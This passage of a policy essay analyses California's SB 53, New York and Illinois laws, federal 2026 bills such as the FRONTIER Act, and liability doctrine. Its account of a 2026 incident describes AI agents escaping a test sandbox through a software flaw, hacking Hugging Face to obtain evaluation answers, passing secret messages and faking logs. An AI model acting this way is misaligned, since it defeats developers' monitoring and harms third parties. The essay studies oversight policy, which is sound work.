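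The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, hides a reportable incident, makes a materially false statement about its risks, or breaks its own framework. A false statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold and a negligible share for the leading developers, although penalties for several violations would add up.

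In the hypothetical virus test, 30 in 100 novices could plan a dangerous virus with the new model, and 8 in 100 could once it had a filter. Suppose the company's framework bars it from releasing a model if more than 10 in 100 novices succeed. The company may release the filtered version, but if it later switches off the filter to please customers, it breaks its own rule and the state can fine it.

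But the company could also raise its limit to 35 and then switch off the filter. SB 53 allows this as long as the company publishes the new framework, with a justification, within 30 days of the change, so it could release the unfiltered model before publishing either. Under SB 53, a competitor that had set its limit at 40 from the start could expose the public to the same danger without having to revise or justify anything.

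A company that makes strong, specific promises under SB 53 therefore takes on more legal risk than one that makes weak or vague ones. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Future of Life Institute assessment that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. Competition is a more likely cause than SB 53, whose fines are small. The law did not prevent these retreats, but it does make retreating more embarrassing, because a company has to explain material changes publicly.

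### What the state learns and what the public sees

The public can read only some of what SB 53 requires companies to write.

| Document | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | The public, with redactions |
| Report on a new model | No later than the model's release | The public, with redactions |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the company chooses | California's Office of Emergency Services |
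| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | The same office |
| Warning of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| State's anonymized summary of incidents | Yearly from January 1, 2027 | The legislature and the governor |

The Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with wildfires and earthquakes, must review developers' incident reports. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office doesn't have to review their reports. The incident reports and the summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat it. But the exemption also means the public will know least about unreleased models, which are usually the most powerful.

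Employees are the other possible source of information. SB 53 bars a developer from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who warns the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If a covered employee sues over retaliation and shows that the warning contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the warning.

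These protections are strong, but they cover only the few employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Earlier versions of the bill protected employees in general, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the late amendments that narrowed the group. An engineer outside the group can still use California's general whistleblower law, but that law protects reports of illegal conduct. Since SB 53 makes little dangerous conduct illegal, an engineer who reveals a serious but lawful risk might have no protection.

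### May a company run a risk that it has disclosed?

SB 53 does not forbid a developer to impose a catastrophic risk that it has assessed and described honestly, unless the developer's own framework rules that risk out. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that nothing sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. Other laws may still forbid imposing such a risk. SB 53 adds to existing duties and does not limit anyone's rights or remedies, so a developer that complies with it can still lose a negligence suit.

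One could argue that SB 53 ratifies the risk thresholds that companies set for themselves. The legislature knew of the danger, told each company to choose a threshold, and made that threshold enforceable with a fine. The law works much like a license that depends only on whether a company follows its own policy, except that nobody issues the license. A company can also truthfully say that it complies with California's law on catastrophic AI risk, which many customers will take to mean that the state thinks the company's models are safe.

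The opposite view is that SB 53 authorizes nothing. No official approves a framework or judges whether its thresholds are strict enough. A state that punishes false advertising holds sellers to their claims without endorsing their products, and SB 53 arguably treats safety claims the same way. The legislature's findings support this reading. In them, the legislature describes its aim as alerting policymakers and the public to serious risks, and anticipates that smaller companies' models may require more legislation. On this view, legislators put off deciding how much risk is acceptable until they knew more.

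The second view is right about the law's legal effect. Developers could release dangerous models before SB 53, and the act gave them no new permission or defense. The view's claim that the public will get the facts it needs to decide is weaker. People can read a company's own summary of tests that the company chose, but they cannot see the reports on internal use. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, pointed out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on news reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions.

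SB 53 gives people no way to refuse a risk, even if they are well informed about it. Californians can press the legislature for another law, which is a real democratic power, but this is slow, and models can become much more dangerous in the meantime. If legislators learn of a serious danger and still let the companies set the limit on risk, it will be harder to argue that they have only postponed the decision.

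Some people think disclosure is the better permanent policy. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that avoiding approvals before release leaves room to experiment and lets the state base its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. This is good advice for most products, but it is much less persuasive when the first demonstrated harm could be an epidemic. California did, however, get a warning in 2026 that involved no deaths.

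### The first year

The first public accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), Altman had said that the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's system for classifying risks. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

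A model can reach the "high" category without violating SB 53. Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on whether its framework promised particular safeguards for such a model and whether the company used them. The attorney general could seek a fine if OpenAI ignored a clear promise, but if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI could argue that it had complied. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no equivalent rule for frameworks.

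The Hugging Face attack in July was a much more serious test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and KQED reported that the company had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They were apparently looking for the answers to OpenAI's evaluation. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

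At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The statute recognizes four types of critical safety incident, and three of them clearly did not apply. Unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk would presumably have to approach 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

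The fourth type is less clear. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. KQED wrote that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. Mission Local, citing an investigation by the AI research group METR, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. If they did this to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, there is a reasonable argument that the company had to report it. The state could answer that an attack on one website did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, but hundreds of agents cooperating to escape and hack seems like fairly good evidence of a material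 increase.

Without a mandatory report, the state had to rely on what OpenAI chose to reveal. The company let METR and another group, Redwood Research, investigate, but limited them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. It had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state's first summary of incidents is not due until January 2027.

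Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill might have led to an earlier report, and its audits, due to begin in 2026, might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. Its ban on unreasonable risk would probably not have stopped the test, because the ban exempted internal use of a model for evaluation.

### The state turns to older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September and announced it in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in November. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

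The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to comply with its own internal policies. It also says that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 was supposed to punish misleading statements and broken policies, provided the policies were part of the published framework. Yet the heading of the complaint cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, both far older than SB 53. Under SB 53, the state can seek only a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The older laws let it also ask the court for an injunction and for "abatement", an order to remove a danger to the public, and this suit asks for both.

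If Bonta wins, a court may impose precautions that no legislature or agency has written. The case also supports the view that SB 53 did not authorize OpenAI's conduct, because the state argues that the conduct was unlawful under other statutes. But in June 2026, none of these laws specified how much risk a company could take.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company now wanted a tougher law. OpenAI said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", as quoted in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). Newsom also changed his position. On September 18 he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, and LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed.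 The order also told agencies to speed up work on two new auditing laws. Moses explains that SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors and that AB 1405 requires auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit.

On November 18, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced agency recommendations that would change the basic design of SB 53. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards. Developers would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and would report more kinds of incident. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

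In the same announcement, Newsom accused President Trump of leaving regulation to the companies, "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". SB 53 also leaves the crucial decisions to the companies, although it makes them publish the results. State standards with real limits could turn California's law into one that authorizes a level of risk, but a standard that required only a shutdown plan and an auditor would still let companies choose the level. The recommendations need new legislation in any case, and Moses notes that a California bill normally takes effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make it urgent.

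### New York and Illinois

New York has enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE), which Alex Bores wrote as a state assembly member. Like SB 53, it requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, RAISE differs in giving developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of SB 53's 15 days, and in not protecting whistleblowers. The shorter deadline, which SB 1047 also had, helps when officials could still contain a danger, but only if the law defines the incident as reportable. The Hugging Face attack showed how much that definition matters. The lack of whistleblower protection is a more serious weakness in a disclosure law, because employees may be the only people who can tell the state that a company's report is false.

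Illinois followed with S.B. 315, which is separate from an Illinois bill on developers' liability. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists S.B. 315 with the California and New York laws as enacted legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Similar state laws are convenient for developers, who can use much of the same paperwork in each state. The laws also give officials in three states a reason to check whether a company's claims are true, unless Congress displaces them first. But additional disclosure laws do little for a Chicago resident who thinks the company's threshold is too high.

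## The 2026 federal proposals to audit, correct or block models

In June 2026 two House members published a draft that would have overridden the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Seven weeks later Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, replaced it with the FRONTIER Act. That bill would let companies train and release models without approval, but licensed auditors would examine the largest developers and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a dangerous model. Other members of both chambers wrote rival versions, and Congress had passed none of the bills by early December.

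### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), combined safety rules for frontier developers with sections on job training, cybersecurity and research. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to ArcaMax, a news syndicator. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against the override in Trahan's home state. A week after the draft appeared, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a leading House Democrat as undercutting the draft.

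Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped their test environment. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, including Trahan. The new bill kept the safety rules, added the emergency power and dropped most of the rest, including a section protecting whistleblowers. Its removal is a real loss because the bill depends heavily on what companies report.

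The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers, each with its own duties and those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by its release; report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
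| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | Hire a licensed organization to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

The spending test partly closes SB 53's gap for startups that have billions from investors and few sales. The $50 million revenue threshold is much easier to reach than SB 53's $500 million, but a company with no sales would still stay in the lowest tier. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, puts the value of SSI, an AI company, at $32 billion. If SSI trained a large enough model and kept it private, it would have to report incidents but would not have to publish anything.

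A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could also raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. Lowering the computing threshold as algorithms improve, which Altman had said might be necessary, would take another act of Congress.

A large developer would be barred from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file at the Commerce Department. Like the deployment ban in the senators' 2025 testing bill, this is effectively a registration requirement rather than a license, because the company lifts the prohibition itself by filing a form and paying a fee. A private company would have to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The department would publish a list of companies that have filed, and a company that fails to file would owe $10,000 a day.

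The duty to publish and follow a safety framework comes from SB 53, but enforcement would be stronger. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day, and a court could order the developer to comply. The developer would still choose the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. The Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for frameworks and might use them to insist on stricter thresholds. However, the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, which is the sponsors' own account, calls the rulemaking power "narrow".

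Incident reporting improves the most. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the June draft. Unlike SB 53, the bill counts the loss of control of a model as an incident even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within three days of learning that its agents were responsible. But the July text dropped one category that was in the June draft, "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". That category might have provided useful early warnings, although it could also have overwhelmed the department with reports of users tricking chatbots.

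### A license for the auditors

The bill's only true license is for "independent verification organizations", which would examine very large developers. These organizations would need a license from the Under Secretary, who must first find that they are independent of the AI industry and that their methods are good enough. The auditors who check each year whether a large developer has followed its own framework would not need a license.

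A licensed verifier would have a harder job than those auditors, because it must judge whether the framework and the safeguards are adequate. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the department and the developer simultaneously, so the developer could not negotiate the wording before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about any recommended repairs, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that was enough. The public would get a redacted copy of the report. The reviews would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

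The developer hires its own verifier, an arrangement that worked badly when banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities before 2008. The bill addresses this reasonably well by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's license if models it passed turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had pointed out the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The Government Accountability Office would also report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent. But verifiers would be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the license would be the main penalty they faced.

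Private verifiers barely exist yet. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the government must do the checking itself until a private market develops. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argued, of another proposed framework, that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent, with only about five frontier laboratories to assess. The FRONTIER Act would give very large developers up to a year to hire a verifier, starting when the first verifier with room for a client received its license. If no qualified organization applied for a license, the duty to hire one would never begin.

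The bigger weakness is that the July bill does not clearly require a developer to fix the problems a verifier reports. In the hypothetical virus test, a very large developer might switch off its filter, so that 30 in 100 novices could again plan a dangerous virus. Once the verifier concluded that the safeguards no longer worked, it would have seven days to report this. The developer would then have seven days to reply, and could reply that it planned to do nothing. The bill does penalize a developer for refusing access, missing a report or lying in one. The rules on verification must also cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but this probably refers to the verifiers, since only they hold licenses.

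Trahan's November revision added corrective orders, which would let an official require a company to fix a serious defect without first declaring an emergency.

### The power to suspend a model

Under the July text, the Commerce Secretary could restrict or suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could also act without a referral.

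The Secretary would normally first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip both if there was no time. A provisional order would take effect when the company received it and would last at most 45 days. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would require a written finding and would last 90 days. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

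The deadlines constrain the government more than the company. If the company asked for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary used all the time allowed, only five days would remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. The Secretary could not then issue another provisional order on the same facts. A final order would also lapse unless the Secretary made a fresh finding every 90 days, so a model that officials had already judged dangerous would become lawful again if they did nothing.

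The reach of this power depends on how the bill defines "imminent". It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and its underlying definition of catastrophic risk is nearly the same as SB 53's. Read literally, this requires only that the risk exists now, though most people would take "imminent" to mean that the disaster is about to happen. A model that gave amateurs real help with pathogens would qualify on the day of its release, even if nobody was yet trying to misuse it. Courts usually follow a statute's own definition, but a judge might hesitate to let officials shut down a business on such a broad reading. Congress should settle this in the text, because the broad reading would turn a power meant for emergencies into a general power over dangerous models.

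A broad reading would also widen the bill's most surprising restriction, which makes the emergency section the only means by which any federal official, "including the President", could limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other attempt. The restriction would bring some order to the administration's informal interventions, but it would also stop an agency from using an older statute in a crisis if the Commerce Secretary did not want to act.

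### Rival versions of the same power

A second House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. The bill, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would also require developers to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement, so a company might receive a Commerce order that it can't quickly obey. In August, Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted the act to include rules on containing models.

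Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before their release. Opponents blocked the bill on September 29. The power to block a model's release is much more useful when officials have early access to the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may publish its report on the day it releases the model, and if the company is below the top tier, Commerce officials might first hear of the model that day.

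Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the majority leader, discussed a bill that would pair a duty of care with a power to block releases, but the talks stalled. The two measures fit together well because the duty would apply to every covered model, including those that officials never looked at, while the power to block could prevent a disaster that a court could only punish afterward.

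The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which three House members released in outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, have outsiders check companies' work, and give the government emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That wording is narrower and much clearer than the FRONTIER Act's definition. The sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text.

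*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further on standards. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens. These levels would give officials a published reason for stopping a model, which most of the other proposals lack. Examiners would work inside the companies.

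Anthropic also drafted a bill, and Politico published a leaked copy in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. Such an effect would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's June essay, in which he called for a government power to block unsafe models.

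### How a power to block differs from a license

A licensing law and a power to block can produce very different results even when the same people run the same tests. Suppose a federal office has enough staff to review half of all new frontier models, and recognizes four out of five of the dangerous ones it reviews. With a power to block, it would stop 40% of the dangerous models. A licensing law would keep 90% of them off the market, because models the office had not reviewed could not be released. Half of the harmless models would also have to wait.

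If the office could review everything, both systems would stop 80% of the dangerous models. The difference in this example comes entirely from unreviewed models, so staffing matters much more for a power to block. The Institute for Security and Technology criticized its framework on this ground. That plan required a federal evaluation before release but let developers go ahead if the evaluators missed a deadline, so the requirement would hold back only the models the agency could evaluate in time.

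As with the two drafts of 2024, unclear evidence favors the developer under a power to block and counts against it under a license. Favoring the developer seems a poor rule for models that might help kill thousands of people, because uncertainty about such a model is a reason to wait. Supporters of blocking can reasonably say that the rule protects useful products from officials' guesses.

An agency considering a license also decides before anyone depends on the product. By the time the Secretary uses an emergency power, hospitals and businesses may already rely on the model, and suspending it will be far more disruptive. Officials who would have refused a license might well hesitate to suspend a model already in use. An order would also come too late to contain any weights that the developer had published.

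Blocking needs a smaller bureaucracy, gives officials fewer chances to do favors, leaves ordinary releases alone, and raises fewer constitutional problems. As long as someone is monitoring the models, these are good reasons to prefer it in a country that releases several frontier models a month and has no reliable test for most dangers.

### Who answers when officials do nothing?

Suppose a verifier warns the Secretary about a model, the Secretary does nothing, and the model later helps cause an epidemic. Has the government approved the risk?

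A government that could block a model but doesn't has not legally authorized it, because the company never needed permission and no official signed anything. The law is also right to treat inaction this way. Governments leave many preventable harms unprevented, and if each omission counted as consent, the police, for example, would have authorized every burglary they failed to stop.

This defense works well for a model that no official has examined, but badly once a verifier has referred a specific model, with reasons, to the Secretary, who has the power to stop it. The Secretary then knows about the danger and must choose whether to stop the model or leave the public exposed. Letting it continue is in substance a decision, even if not a formal one, and the developer's judgment of the risk prevails because the Secretary allowed it to.

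The FRONTIER Act would make that decision nearly invisible. The Secretary "may" issue an order but need not answer a referral or explain a refusal. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days and a report twice a year on orders, hearings and lawsuits, but the bill does not require the department to list the referrals it did not act on. The company can ask for a hearing and go to court, but the people who might be harmed can do neither.

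They would probably fail if they sued anyway. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the courts to make the FDA act against the use of drugs it had not approved for lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's choice not to enforce the law. Congress can change that presumption in a statute by telling the agency when it must act, but the FRONTIER Act does not do this.

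Voters could still hold the President responsible for what the Secretary failed to do, but only if they found out. A modest amendment would help by requiring the Secretary to answer each referral in writing within a week and the department to report every refusal to Congress, in secret where necessary. The default would stay the same, but a named official would have to take responsibility for the choice.

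### Policies without a vote in Congress

Meanwhile, in December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI laws. It directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge them in court, and it tied some federal broadband money to whether a state's AI laws were too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and all three frontier laws survived it, but the threat of lawsuits and lost funding can make state legislators hesitate.

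Trump's order of June 2, 2026 set up the voluntary scheme for early access to models. Earlier drafts provided for 90 days of access, but the final version reduced this to up to 30, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). Nobody outside the administration had a formal chance to object to the change, whereas a shorter period set by Congress would at least have required a vote.

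On September 29, the day opponents blocked Warner's bill, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Trump was elected and can speak for the country in a way that a company cannot, which made the accord more than a private arrangement. But it needed the companies' signatures, so each company had a power to refuse that no member of the public had. Such an accord can be useful and quick, but it can restrain the companies only as much as they will accept. In that respect, it comes closer to ratifying their judgment than anything in the FRONTIER Act does.

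### Displacing state law

Arguments over preemption are often about cost. Companies want one set of rules, and the CSIS report says the federal government worries about overregulation and has actively opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. The underlying dispute is over whether the public in a single state or in the country as a whole gets to decide how much danger everyone will bear.

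The case for having Congress regulate frontier AI is stronger than many safety advocates admit. Companies will rarely build a separate model for each state, so when California regulates frontier AI, it also regulates for people in Ohio who cannot vote there. Only Congress represents everyone in the country who shares the risk. But Congress has not decided anything. If it overrides state laws and replaces them with little, the decision will pass from three state legislatures back to the developers.

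Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued in Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The June draft did poorly by this measure, since critics could point to state protections for children and consumers that the draft lacked. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act think it does better. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases.

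The override is narrower. States could not impose new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. They could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate how people use AI. The sponsors' summary names SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. In exchange, residents of those states would get faster incident reports, outside verification and a federal government with the power to suspend a model, none of which SB 53 provides. For the largest companies, this looks like a reasonable trade.

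The June draft's override would have expired after three years, forcing Congress to revisit the question, but the July text has no expiry date. The override would also take effect at once, while the department would have 180 days to set up its incident-reporting system and large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. In the meantime, California could not enforce its current rules. Congress could fix this with one sentence delaying the override until the federal duties take effect.

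The override also applies to more developers than the duties do. It protects anyone who builds an AI model, including companies too small for any federal tier. If a cheap specialized model were good at designing pathogens, its developer would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act, and a state could not require the developer to disclose the danger or submit to an audit. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it did not cover such models.

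Most important for licensing, the bill would forbid states to require "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" as a condition of training or releasing a model, where the purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. Congress would thus rule out state licenses without creating a federal one. The bill would also block some of what Newsom's agencies recommended in November, notably independent testing. An emergency shutdown power might survive, because it is not disclosure, auditing or reporting. By the same reasoning, a state could perhaps ban models above some level of danger, but it could not require anyone to let an outsider check whether a model exceeded that level, so the ban would be hard to enforce. A court might also find that such a law conflicts with the federal scheme.

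State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules. However, if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop until the federal one ended. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* raised this problem with the June draft, and the July text keeps the arrangement. An administration friendly to a developer could delay a strong state case by filing a weak federal one.

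Under the SAFE AI Act, either Congress or a state could demand more caution, but neither could reduce it alone. Jacobs called the Act's rules "a floor – not a ceiling", and Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The strictest large state might therefore set the rules for everybody, and people elsewhere could lose or wait for useful products because of a law they had no vote on. That is a real complaint, but a less serious one than having to bear a risk of mass death without a vote.

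### The Congress that convenes in January

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and preventing AI's worst harms is on their agenda, according to the Associated Press story *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026), published in Broadband Breakfast. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that members were already previewing their plans. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance specialist, told the magazine that both parties seemed to support safety requirements, possibly including independent testing and incident reports. Sanders was still pressing for his pause and ban.

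Like the senators' testing bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse on January 3 unless Congress passes it first. In the new Congress, Obernolte will be in the minority and Trahan in the majority, which may help her proposed corrective orders and hurt his proposed override of state laws. A new bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Trump's June order avoided mandatory licensing, so a compromise is more likely to combine audits with an emergency power than to require a license.

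## What official approval does to the right to sue

Brad Smith compared an AI license to a driver's license, which does not protect its holder from lawsuits. A licensed driver who carelessly hits a pedestrian still has to pay damages. If the license also took away the pedestrian's claim, the state would have permitted the injury as well as the driving. Whether injured people can still sue is therefore the clearest legal test of whether official approval authorizes a risk. Most AI bills preserve that right, but a few have offered developers immunity, in one case from suits over the disasters that licensing is supposed to prevent.

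### What Parliament permits

English law has a defense called statutory authority. If Parliament authorizes an activity, people cannot sue over harm that the activity inevitably causes. The leading case is *Allen v Gulf Oil Refining* (1981). A 1965 Act let Gulf buy land compulsorily near Milford Haven, in Wales, for an oil refinery. Elsie Allen, who lived nearby, sued over the smell, noise and vibration. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by four to one that Parliament had authorized Gulf to run a refinery there as well as build one, and so had authorized any nuisance that a refinery on that site would inevitably cause.

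Gulf had to prove that the nuisance was unavoidable even with reasonable care, and it remained liable for anything worse. But Allen had to bear the unavoidable part without compensation. Lord Denning, in the lower court, had thought this wrong because he would not assume that Parliament meant to let a private company harm innocent people without redress.

A permit from an official usually protects a company from lawsuits much less than an Act of Parliament does. In *Barr v Biffa Waste Services* (2012), the Court of Appeal held that a landfill's environmental permit did not excuse its smells. Courts would probably treat an AI license from an agency the same way unless the statute behind it clearly provided otherwise.

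The defense also fits catastrophic risk badly, because an epidemic is not an inevitable result of releasing a model in the way that some smell is an inevitable result of refining oil. A developer might answer that disaster becomes likely once the state has licensed enough models. If each of 1,000 models carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the chance of at least one is about 63%. But a court would probably focus on the particular model that did the damage, and releasing that model did not make disaster inevitable.

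### When federal approval displaces a claim

American courts normally treat compliance with a regulation as evidence of care. According to the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a jury may count compliance in a company's favor and still find that the company should have taken more precautions. Regulations are usually minimum standards, and officials may have written them before anyone knew of the danger.

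A legislature can make compliance a stronger defense against lawsuits. From 1996, Michigan barred most suits over FDA-approved drugs unless the company had deceived or bribed the agency. The state repealed the bar in 2023.

Congress can go further and displace state claims everywhere, as *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) illustrates. A Medtronic balloon catheter had burst in an artery of Charles Riegel's heart. The FDA had approved the catheter after its most demanding review, which took an average of 1,200 hours per application. Federal law forbids states to set safety requirements for medical devices that differ from or add to federal ones. The Court held, eight to one, that a verdict for Riegel would impose such a requirement, because it would mean that the approved catheter should have had a different design or label. He could have sued only if Medtronic had broken the federal rules.

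Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, defended this result on the ground that a jury sees only the injured patient, while the agency also considers the patients the device has helped. This reasoning comes close to treating approval as a final decision about how much harm is acceptable.

Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost her hand and forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug and its label, but a jury found that Wyeth should have warned more strongly against the method of injection. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict six to three in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009).

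The wording of the two statutes explains much of the difference. Congress displaced state requirements for medical devices in 1976 but never did so for prescription drugs. Another reason is that Medtronic could not change its catheter's design without the FDA's permission, whereas Wyeth could strengthen its warning first and seek approval afterwards, so it could have obeyed both the agency and the jury. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), which involved similar suits, the Court ruled for the makers of generic drugs, who must copy the brand-name label.

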